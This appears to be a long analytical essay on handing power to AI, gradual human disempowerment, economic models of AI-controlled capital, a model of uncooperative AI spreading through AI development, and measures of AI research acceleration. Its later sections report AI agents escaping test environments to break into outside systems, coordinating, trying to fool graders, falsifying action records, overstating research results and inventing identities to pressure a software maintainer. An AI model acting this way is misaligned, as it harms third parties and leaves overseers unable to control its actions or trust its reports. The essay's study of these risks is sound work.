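People who handed power to AI would lose control of their civilisation even if the AI made excellent decisions. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes meeting people in San Francisco, including an employee of a leading AI company, who casually expected a benevolent AI to rule everyone. She writes that in the optimistic versions of this future, people become "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer direct. She can't see what democracy would mean there, and she doubts that anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. Even if someone could, she would still object to the loss of control, because her objection concerns who decides as well as how well people live.

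Bentham's Bulldog finds it plausible that democracy is valuable only because it leads to good decisions. People already let elected representatives decide for them, and few object to stopping children from voting. But voters can dismiss their representatives, and children can vote once they grow up. Handing power to AI is more like passing it to future generations, because every generation permanently gives up power to successors whose values it can't control. Those successors govern themselves, though, whereas after a handover to AI, people not yet born would live under decisions that no human had made.

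The blogger also replies that the potential benefits outweigh the loss of human self-government. If AI systems were more likely than humans to protect digital minds, a handover might greatly benefit billions of beings for each human who lost a say. This argument also requires digital minds to be conscious and very numerous. And it assumes that one being's loss of self-government can be weighed against other beings' gains in wellbeing, which is part of what Teslo's side would dispute.

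The disagreement became public in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters argue that once AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use if the evidence shows they are safer.

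Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the suggestion that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a drug, and said that society should never give up self-determination for the sake of efficiency. The distinction shows a limit of the comparison with cars. Nearly everyone agrees that cars should avoid crashes, which are easy to count, but a government also has to decide what to aim for. The distinction would be hard to maintain, though, if officials delegated thousands of separate tasks whose results together determined policy.

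A separate problem is that a few thousand people at AI companies can't consent for everyone else, even if they are right about what would be best. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate by Teslo that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, and says the idea is extremely unpopular with the public. Teslo's figure is one observer's guess, but even unanimous support within that community wouldn't mean that the rest of humanity had consented.

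Bentham's Bulldog hopes a handover could happen through ordinary liberal politics. If digital minds gained the right to vote and became numerous enough, they would eventually make nearly all the decisions. But software is easy to copy, so a company that could shape its systems' values might make enough copies to form a majority of voters. To prevent power grabs, the blogger suggests an international project, or a rule that the leading companies' AI systems must agree on a plan before governments hand over power. Their agreement would be less reassuring if similar training had given them the same faults. Under either safeguard, ordinary people would have a say only if their governments consulted them first.

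People might also agree only because they think they have no choice. The Harvard Crimson (2026), in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, describes a lecture in which Ball said that people in the industry largely accept control by AI because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. If voters felt the same way, a public vote for it would be poor evidence of consent.

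Opponents of handover therefore need a believable alternative. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his colleague Greg Brockman argue in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *Being Against Handoverism* that handover is not a good solution, but the only better plan he knows of is not building superintelligent AI at all. If he is right, anyone who builds such systems while promising to keep humans in charge doesn't know how to keep that promise.

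## Economic models and historical comparisons

For more than a century, workers have received about 60 per cent of American national income, according to figures that Kulveit and colleagues cite. If machines did all the work, that share would go to whoever owned the machines. People could then keep control of the economy through ownership, much as retirees can live on dividends from companies they never worked for, but only if humans owned the machines and the machines did what their owners wanted.

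### Income without work

Davidson gives three reasons in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* to expect human owners to stay rich. If AI systems earn no wages, all income comes from capital, which humans own. If they do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to subsistence, which for software means the cost of its chips and electricity. An employer who can copy a worker in minutes has no reason to pay more than that. And if AI systems still earned more, governments could tax their income at over 50 per cent and give the money to people. Davidson also doubts that competition would lead AI systems to own property, because someone who tells an AI to make as much money as possible, and never checks on it, can compete just as hard and keep the profits.

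Kulveit replied that owners also have to own the right assets. He relied on Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), which argues that a technological revolution creates new kinds of capital and that most of the growth goes to new firms, so a fund that holds today's large companies would miss much of it. Davidson answered that AI systems could find investments for people, as venture capitalists do now. One of Kulveit's co-authors objected that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, even with AI advisers. Another participant pointed out that the legal barriers would shut out most AI systems too. The barriers therefore don't give AI systems an advantage over humanity as a whole, but they do limit the gains to the few people who are allowed to invest.

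Kulveit's other answer was that property is secure only because the state enforces people's rights, though people in Britain or the United States tend to take that security for granted. Taxing AI would also require a willing state. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does today. Kulveit replied that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a wage, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. This is a good answer, and it means that ownership can't protect people from a government that has stopped caring about them, because ownership depends on that government.

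### What models of full automation assume

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models an economy's output as Y = F(K, G(H, AI)), where K is physical capital, including chips and robots, H is human mental work, and AI is software. G combines the instructions that machines need from humans and software.

As long as some essential tasks need a human, human work is scarce and keeps a stable share of income in the long run. Once AI can do every essential task, that share falls towards zero. The share earned by AI software also falls towards zero, because companies can copy software onto any suitable hardware. Hardware becomes the scarce input, and its owners collect nearly all the income.

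This fits Davidson's prediction that AI wages would be low. But the model's baseline version assumes that human-owned companies collect the AI's earnings. Growiec and colleagues also describe a "dual human–TAI economy" (TAI stands for transformative AI) in which AI systems control their own earnings, either because companies give them control in order to compete or because the systems take it. The systems then buy hardware, and their share of all capital tends towards 100 per cent even if they respect human property. In the model's equations, income that goes to AI systems affects people in the same way as income that goes to foreigners.

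That result seems to depend on a further assumption, that people can't rent their hardware to the AI part of the dual economy or buy shares in it. If they could, their wealth might grow as fast as the AI part, even though the human part grows slowly because it still relies on human work, with AI as a tool at most. The model can't show whether they could, because its authors deliberately leave market structure open.

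By contrast, *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) assumes that AI systems remain property. In the past, they argue, machines and workers needed each other. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich accumulated more capital, wages rose and the return on capital fell. Robots that needed no workers would stay useful however many there were. Nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when such robots arrived, or to their heirs, and especially to those who saved the most.

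The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. The highest recorded for any country's incomes is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could raise the coefficient to about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, so under full automation they would have nothing to live on unless someone supported them.

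New entrepreneurs now regularly overtake old investors in wealth. Trammell and Patel expect this to end once the entrepreneurs are themselves "pieces of capital, owned and passed down". Millidge also imagines AI entrepreneurs, but his are independent and keep some of what they make. The models differ on human control mainly because they rest on different assumptions about whether an AI is property or an owner.

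Most AI systems will probably be property, at least at first. Christiano, in *Machine Intelligence and Capital*, observes that machines, land and ideas, unlike people, can usually be owned and controlled by whoever produces them. Even Millidge sees little direct economic incentive to build AI with long-term aims of its own, since customers want AI that follows instructions. He expects independent systems to come from mistakes, from hostile people, or from companies that allow a little more autonomy each year. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which considers companies run by AI on behalf of human owners, notes that an owner would not naturally let the AI spend the company's assets on its own whims.

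But the owner would have to notice, and shareholders already know much less about a company than its managers do. Millidge thinks shareholders can usually prevent only the worst abuses. An AI manager could make decisions faster than any shareholder could read about them, so AI systems could control a great deal that they did not own.

### A worked example

Suppose humans control 99 per cent of the world's assets, which grow by 20 per cent a year, and AI systems control the other 1 per cent, which grows by 30 per cent. These numbers are invented, and "control" here means deciding what the assets are used for, regardless of who legally owns them.

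Each year, the ratio of AI-controlled to human-controlled assets rises by a factor of 1.30/1.20, or about 8.3 per cent. The AI systems' share reaches 5 per cent after 20 years, 20 per cent after 40 and half after about 57. By then, human-controlled assets have grown more than 30,000-fold, so in this extreme form of relative disempowerment, people could be very rich when they lost their majority.

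The table shows what happens under other assumptions, with human-controlled assets always growing by 20 per cent.

| AI systems' starting share | Yearly growth of AI-controlled assets | Years until control is equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 57 |
| 10% | 30% | 27 |
| 0.1% | 30% | 86 |
| 1% | 22% | 278 |
| 1% | 20% | Never |

The gap in growth rates matters more than the starting share. Giving AI systems ten times as much at the start roughly halves the time the shift takes, but narrowing the gap from ten percentage points to two makes it take almost five times as long. Davidson's case is therefore strong if AI advisers can invest people's money as well as any AI invests its own, because the shares would then stay constant.

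AI systems could increase their share of assets without being better investors. If everyone earned a 30 per cent return, but humans spent a third of their earnings while AI systems reinvested everything, the result would be the same as in the original example. Even if both sides' assets grew at the same rate, each side would control half after 68 years if 1 per cent of human-controlled assets passed into AI control every year. Millidge similarly argues that existing owners can't keep their share of a growing economy unless they capture all the new value, and he thinks they probably capture less than half. But the newcomers who captured the rest in the past were other people, so his estimate is weak evidence of how much would pass to AI.

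People could also stop the shift by taking some assets back. In the first year of the original example, AI-controlled assets grow from 1 to 1.3 while the total grows from 100 to 120.1. To keep the AI share at 1 per cent, people would have to take back about 0.1, which is 7.6 per cent of what the AI systems control, and the same percentage every year after that. If people waited until AI systems controlled half of all assets, they would have to take back only 3.8 per cent of AI-controlled assets each year. But that would be 2 per cent of all the world's assets instead of less than 0.1 per cent, and the AI systems would have half the world's resources to resist with.

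To apply this model to the real world, economists would need to know how much property AI systems direct in ways that no human could change, and whether it grows faster than other property after tax and spending. They would also need to know how much other property comes under such control each year, and whether a government could still enforce a transfer. Ordinary ownership records would not be enough, because they show who owns an asset but not whether that person could redirect it.

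### A model of whether AI stays cooperative

Human owners depend on their AI managers' cooperation. In 2026 the research group EleutherAI published a mathematical model, mainly by David Johnston, of whether AI would keep cooperating with human oversight as it took over the work of building more AI. The model works somewhat like the example above, with two populations that grow at different rates, but it is about AI development rather than wealth.

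The model's main variable is the share of AI development work that is uncooperative, which starts at 5 per cent. Work counts as uncooperative if a sufficiently good later audit would flag it as misbehaviour and it tends to pass the same behaviour on to later systems. The model also tracks how much work humans do relative to AI, how many known faults developers haven't fixed, and how many ways misbehaviour can escape detection.

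Uncooperative systems help build successors like themselves. Well-meaning humans and AI systems also produce some uncooperative work by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage and estimates at about 6 per cent. Developers find and fix some of it with help from cooperative AI. But uncooperative systems get better at avoiding detection, and automation creates new places where faults can go unnoticed, even if no AI is trying to hide them. Monitoring improves with more cooperative AI and worsens with more uncooperative AI, so a shift in either direction reinforces itself.

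On the central estimates, the uncooperative share settles at about 25 per cent, well above the 10 per cent that EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily treats as high risk. It passes 10 per cent roughly 1.4 years after AI begins to contribute as much to AI development as humans do. Any one of these changes would keep it below 10 per cent:

- AI systems cause about half as much leakage as estimated.
- Uncooperative systems are at least 30 per cent less effective than cooperative ones at reproducing themselves.
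- Developers put about three times as much effort into monitoring.
- Developers fix known faults about six times as fast.

Slightly more pessimistic estimates lead to a full takeover. Making human developers more careful has no lasting effect, because their work soon becomes a tiny part of the total.

EleutherAI also sampled many combinations of estimates, and the uncooperative share stayed below 10 per cent in 35 per cent of them. The chance of a good outcome rose to 60 per cent if developers were seeing no more misbehaviour than today by the time AI matched the human contribution, and fell to 29 per cent if they were seeing more. But every path to a good outcome looked almost identical to one that ended badly, so a clean record could not prove that things were going well.

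The model measures time by the growth of AI work rather than in years, so fast and slow progress lead to the same result. This result matters to the argument about takeoff speed, but it follows from assuming that safety work speeds up along with everything else. If some safety work needs human time, slower progress would help.

The 25 per cent figure is not a forecast, because it assumes that all the misbehaviour developers see today could pass itself on, which EleutherAI says is not yet true. If only a tenth of it could, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5 per cent. The evidence for several other important estimates is weak, and EleutherAI trusts the model less once the uncooperative share is large, because the model leaves out open conflict between AI systems and any change of policy. EleutherAI also says that tracking gradual disempowerment is beyond the model's scope. AI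 systems that obediently helped a company make every citizen irrelevant would count as cooperative. The model is more useful for showing that people could lose control to uncooperative AI without any moment that looked like a seizure of power.

### States that live on oil

In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) compare a future state that taxes AI to a rentier state. Rentier states get most of their income from a resource such as oil rather than from their citizens' work, and they are prone to the resource curse.

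Irwin and colleagues also give a formula, from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, for the most a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of national income. The formula is (1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)), where α is the share of income that goes to capital and ε reflects how much taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. If ε is 1, the maximum is 37.5 per cent when capital receives 40 per cent of income, but only about 9 per cent when capital receives 90 per cent. A country could therefore come to depend on AI revenue well before all its workers lost their jobs.

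Citizens of oil states fare very differently from country to country. Many in the Gulf monarchies live comfortably but have little say in how their rulers govern, which is closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment. Irwin and colleagues write that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is clearly wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a best case for an AI economy that resembles a much richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but people without much capital can't affect the wider world. Norway has both oil and a strong democracy, but it was a democracy before it found oil, and most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes. Its example shows that good institutions can survive large oil revenues, but not that they could survive if citizens' work became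 worthless.

In all these countries, humans control the oil. Where ordinary citizens have little power, a ruling family or party has it instead. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that a state can neglect people it doesn't need, and that AI could concentrate power in the same way. It is hardly any evidence that the rulers would lose power too.

### Aristocrats in the Industrial Revolution

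The English aristocracy is a better test of whether owners can lose out. Duvenaud told Wiblin that before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the new entrepreneurs, yet somehow missed out on most of the new wealth. Millidge writes that aristocracies went from dominating society to playing at best a minor part in it within one or two hundred years. In many countries this happened peacefully.

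Millidge explains this partly by what landlords knew. A farm's harvest was fairly predictable, so a landlord could set a rent that took nearly everything the tenant didn't need to survive. But an industrialist who rented a field knew far better than its owner what a mill there would earn, so he could keep most of the profit. Many industrialists also started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so they never needed much of the aristocrats' money.

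It is less clear that the aristocrats became poorer. Duvenaud thinks they did, slightly. Millidge thinks many of their descendants live at least as well as they would have without the Industrial Revolution, and probably better, given modern medicine and travel. A commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* objected that the aristocracy was never a single class with shared interests. A landowner with shares in a railway could profit from changes that ruined a neighbour. This may help explain why aristocrats didn't act together to protect their position, and humans in general are even less united.

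A larger weakness in the comparison comes from Millidge's own account. He notes that industrialists could bargain hard because few people had their skills, while many landowners had land to rent. With AI, the skills would be easy to copy and the hardware scarce, at least in the model by Growiec and colleagues. This would favour the hardware's owners. Unlike an industrialist, an AI can also be owned. The aristocrats' decline is therefore a good warning to anyone holding the wrong assets, but much weaker evidence that human owners as a group would lose out to AI.

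### Monarchs who became figureheads

Kings had formal authority as well as wealth, which makes them more like officials who approve an AI's decisions. The commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* who disputed Kulveit's example of the British monarchy also pointed to the American colonists, who rebelled over unpopular taxes and won their independence, and the French revolutionaries, who executed Louis XVI. On this account, British kings gave up the rest of their power politely only after those events.

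The commenter thought the AI equivalent would be AI systems violently seizing some countries, after which others would surrender to their own AI systems without a fight. That is closer to a takeover than to gradual disempowerment. The history supports both routes, because violence in some places made it sensible to give way peacefully in others. Someone who saw only the later British part would have called it gradual and voluntary.

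Another participant argued that medieval kings were never as powerful as they claimed. Lords put up with a king because he settled their disputes, and they could remove him if he became unpopular. When kings later tried to gain the absolute power they had claimed, others no longer had that reason to tolerate them. This supports Kulveit's view that the person at the top often has less power than it seems, although in this case the people who held the real power were still human.

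Persuasion also played some part. The commenter who described the revolutions pointed out that most of the best writers were commoners, and that kings and aristocrats read them and were sometimes sincerely convinced. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire because no defender of the aristocracy was as witty. AI systems might similarly write the best arguments for giving power to AI. The commenter doubted that this would work as well, because wit would no longer be scarce. Even if people who favoured human control paid for only 1 per cent of the AI systems producing culture, their work might be about as engaging as the rest, and readers could choose it if they preferred it. This reply is fair if people's tastes stay the same, but Kulveit thinks they would change, because whoever produces most of a culture also shapes what people in it prefer.

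## Tests of AI systems: speed of progress and unauthorised action

The aristocrats and kings lost power to other humans, so their history offers little evidence about how quickly AI will improve or how AI systems behave under weak supervision. Researchers can now study both directly. A sudden takeover is more likely if AI speeds up its own development, because governments and rival companies would have less time to notice and respond. A takeover could also happen slowly.

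### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates their chance of success to the human time. In its simplest form, the curve is

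p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a skilled human needs, β reflects how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the system's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. The horizon is therefore the length of task, in human time, that the system completes half the time.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder*, found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach about 2,000 hours, or one working year, in a little under two years.

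The growth rate looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's harder tasks may also have attracted stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the earlier growth was therefore less impressive than it looked, though the best systems are now far past that range.

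METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long a system can work alone. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Systems are reliable only on tasks much shorter than their horizon. If β were 1, a system with a 27-hour horizon would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of under seven hours.

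Most of METR's tasks have clear instructions and can be scored by a computer, and the professionals who set the human times know no more about the project than a new employee would. METR found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result. Its November update added some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and that models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. Designing evaluations and judging arguments are close to the abilities that Greenblatt and Bentham's Bulldog would want to see before a handover.

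The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap between tests and real work is very large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's trend with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A fixed gap of this size would amount to only about a year and a half of progress at the current doubling rate. Naam also claims that the gap is growing, which matters more because it would mean that AI is improving more slowly at real work than METR's trend suggests.

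Even a perfect measure of horizons would provide little evidence about takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Horizons could double every few months because companies keep spending more on chips and staff. Evidence that AI is accelerating its own development would have to show that progress is getting faster and that AI is the cause.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

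Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up the company's progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

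A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's senior executives, seemed to differ. In an interview that The News International published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He may have been referring to newer models. Both statements could also be true of the same period. If improvements get harder to find, a company might need a lot of help from AI just to keep up its old pace, and that help would not show up in a steady index. Still, an executive's general remark is weaker evidence than the October data.

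METR reached a more dramatic conclusion about Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks interviewing employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this question, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in pace, though it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

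METR also guessed that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. This figure matters most for takeoff and is the least certain. Other causes probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. When METR included models from every developer, its estimate of the acceleration fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's older scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

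Part of the difference between the companies may come from what outsiders can see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could find one sudden jump and otherwise no change in pace. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. That can't explain Google DeepMind's result, since its index was also internal. The companies may use AI differently or measure progress differently. One lab doubling its pace while another stays on trend is decent evidence that AI can speed up AI research, but not that it does so everywhere.

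METR has also begun to test this with experiments. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Each was randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this much better evidence of cause than a trend line. But the pilot covers a single task with an easily measured result, and it compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how people would have done without AI.

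### Research that AI does alone

AI that helps human researchers can speed up progress, but the humans remain a bottleneck. A very fast takeoff would probably need AI that can come up with new ideas as well as test them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, an October 2026 study by the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the researchers' method, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments costing thousands of dollars.

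OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their reports, which would be a serious problem for a company that relied on AI to report on its research. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their scores can't show whether they could have invented it.

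*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a similar test with two unpublished papers. Agents, which are AI systems that can carry out long series of actions on their own, had six days to work on each paper's central question. The study found that the agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress towards an answer. The papers' original authors graded the work and rejected both attempts.

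These failures are compatible with METR's finding about Anthropic. Suppose engineering takes up a fraction f of a research project, and AI makes that part s times faster. The whole project then goes 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast. If engineering takes half the time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant engineering would only double the pace. So a company could make progress twice as fast with AI systems that produced no good research ideas, but it could not go faster until they did.

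Epoch's test is a better guide to that next stage than the time horizons, but it used one human method and few models. A single success by a newer model could change the result within months. Today's failures also don't rule out a very fast takeoff later, since the takeoff would begin only once the failures stopped. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds that even then, a shortage of computing power or the need for data from real-world experiments could slow progress.

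### Kokotajlo's forecast

Kokotajlo's own forecast shows how much depends on METR's estimate. In August 2026 he gave a 50 per cent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029, meaning AI so good that a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human team in the world without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) replaced that forecast on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment. The whole team, which includes Kokotajlo, now thinks that such AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The team's members also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent.

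METR estimates that progress has nearly doubled in pace and that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the increase. If that is right, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The team calculates that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although its earlier estimate put events in mid-2026 behind that scenario. Extending recent trends in different ways gives dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028 for a superhuman AI researcher. A fuller model that includes the effects of automation gives February 2027 if the team keeps only the runs that match METR's figure.

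Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of that model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large a speed-up by November. Either the world has changed faster than the model's makers expected or the new measurement is too high. METR's estimate is uncertain enough that the second explanation is quite possible. At the bottom of its range, where overall progress is 1.3 times as fast, AI's contribution would be only about 1.24, which is within what Greenblatt had expected for the year. The team's move to 2027 is reasonable for people who trust METR's central figure, but it depends heavily on that one estimate.

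The forecast is also more informative about when AI will replace researchers than about what happens next. It does imply a quick takeoff, with about a year between today's doubled pace at one company and the automation of all white-collar work. That is near the short end of the one to five years Christiano expected, although he started counting from a different point.

### Unauthorised access to real systems

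In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions during tests against systems outside the test environment. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) compares the cases.

The largest incident began in a test of hacking skills at OpenAI. Agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion partly through its own AI-based defences and announced it on 16 July, before it knew where the agents came from. Five days later, the two companies identified the agents as running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over four and a half days. OpenAI said that earlier models had given up when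 they met the same obstacle to leaving the test environment.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six, involving three models, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. Claude's instructions had described a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection live. In one run, software that Claude released ran on fifteen real systems belonging to people with no connection to the test. Before releasing it, Claude had reasoned that on the real internet this would be an actual attack and "not okay", but it then concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead.

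On 4 August, the AI Security Institute reported 17 unauthorised actions during its tests, 15 by an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the companies' safeguards. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly maintained software project. It invented online identities to pressure the person in charge, who spotted the attempt and refused. The institute found no evidence of harm.

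It isn't reassuring that these incidents were discovered by Hugging Face's defences, a review months later and a careful volunteer. The Institute for Security and Technology found that nobody was monitoring the agents in real time in any of these cases, and it warned that a less well-defended victim might have suffered more damage. It placed the incidents at Level 2 on a scale from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, a fundamental breakdown of the means of control. Incidents reach Level 2 when they spread from a test into real systems and several warning signs point to the same kind of behaviour, in this case gaining resources without permission. The grade is therefore based on what the agents did and where, and doesn't imply that they wanted lasting power.

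### What the agents were trying to do

An AI that breaks rules to finish its assigned task is overreaching, while one that seeks lasting power would try to keep what it gained to use after the task was over. The two can look alike for days, because either might break into a computer. They would act differently once the task was finished, or if someone gave them an easier way to succeed.

The Institute for Security and Technology concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face incident seemed focused on completing their tasks, or appearing to, with no broader goal. The best evidence on this comes from Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, who spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that mistakes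 in the test had made impossible. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents spent most of their effort trying to fool the program that graded them. Within hours, they found a way to produce correct-looking answers, but they believed the grader would also check the record of their actions and reject answers they had obtained dishonestly. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI hadn't included that check, so the agents spent days trying to defeat a safeguard that didn't exist. This behaviour matches the fitness-seeking that Redwood described much better than it matches a plan to take over the world.

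More worryingly, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway. They researched how to falsify the records of what they had done, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7 per cent of the records that the investigators assessed. Some agents even risked failing their own task to gain information for the other agents, which is odd behaviour for a system that aims only to maximise its own score.

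The incident therefore supports one part of the argument for takeover more than another. An ordinary test score was enough to give the agents reason to gain access, hide their actions and find allies, which supports the claim that very different goals can lead to this behaviour. The incident gives little support to the claim that AI systems will have goals that extend across the world and far into the future. But the end of the attack doesn't prove that the agents' aims were limited. Many of the runs stopped on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why, so nobody saw what the agents would have done with more time.

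The incident also bears on Onni's comparison with shareholders, who are safe because millions of workers would struggle to act together. Hundreds of agents coordinated within three days, and one of them handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments during the periods when it was active. Coordination was unusually easy for them because they ran on a few models from one company and were attempting the same kind of test. A government that bought AI advisers from several companies might be safer, but one that ran thousands of copies of a single model couldn't assume they would struggle to coordinate.

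The records were so long that the investigators had to rely heavily on AI systems to read them, and those systems were often unreliable. The data lacked a small part of the activity, and the investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, in her personal opinion, the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get. It does seem to have been a major warning shot. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for a briefing, state attorneys general told it to preserve its records, and the company let outside investigators in. This is roughly how Garfinkel hoped people would respond to early failures. It is unclear whether the response will change how companies train and supervise their systems.

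### Cheating that spreads

The agents at OpenAI had something like a coordinator, but misbehaviour can also spread without one, as Sumer Vaid found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026). Vaid ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, and registered the plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the striking results.

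The main experiments used agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone. After seeing a teammate cheat and get away with it, 94 per cent of them cheated too. Rejecting the teammate's cheat reduced this very little, so the agents weren't simply learning which cheats work. The cheating also carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

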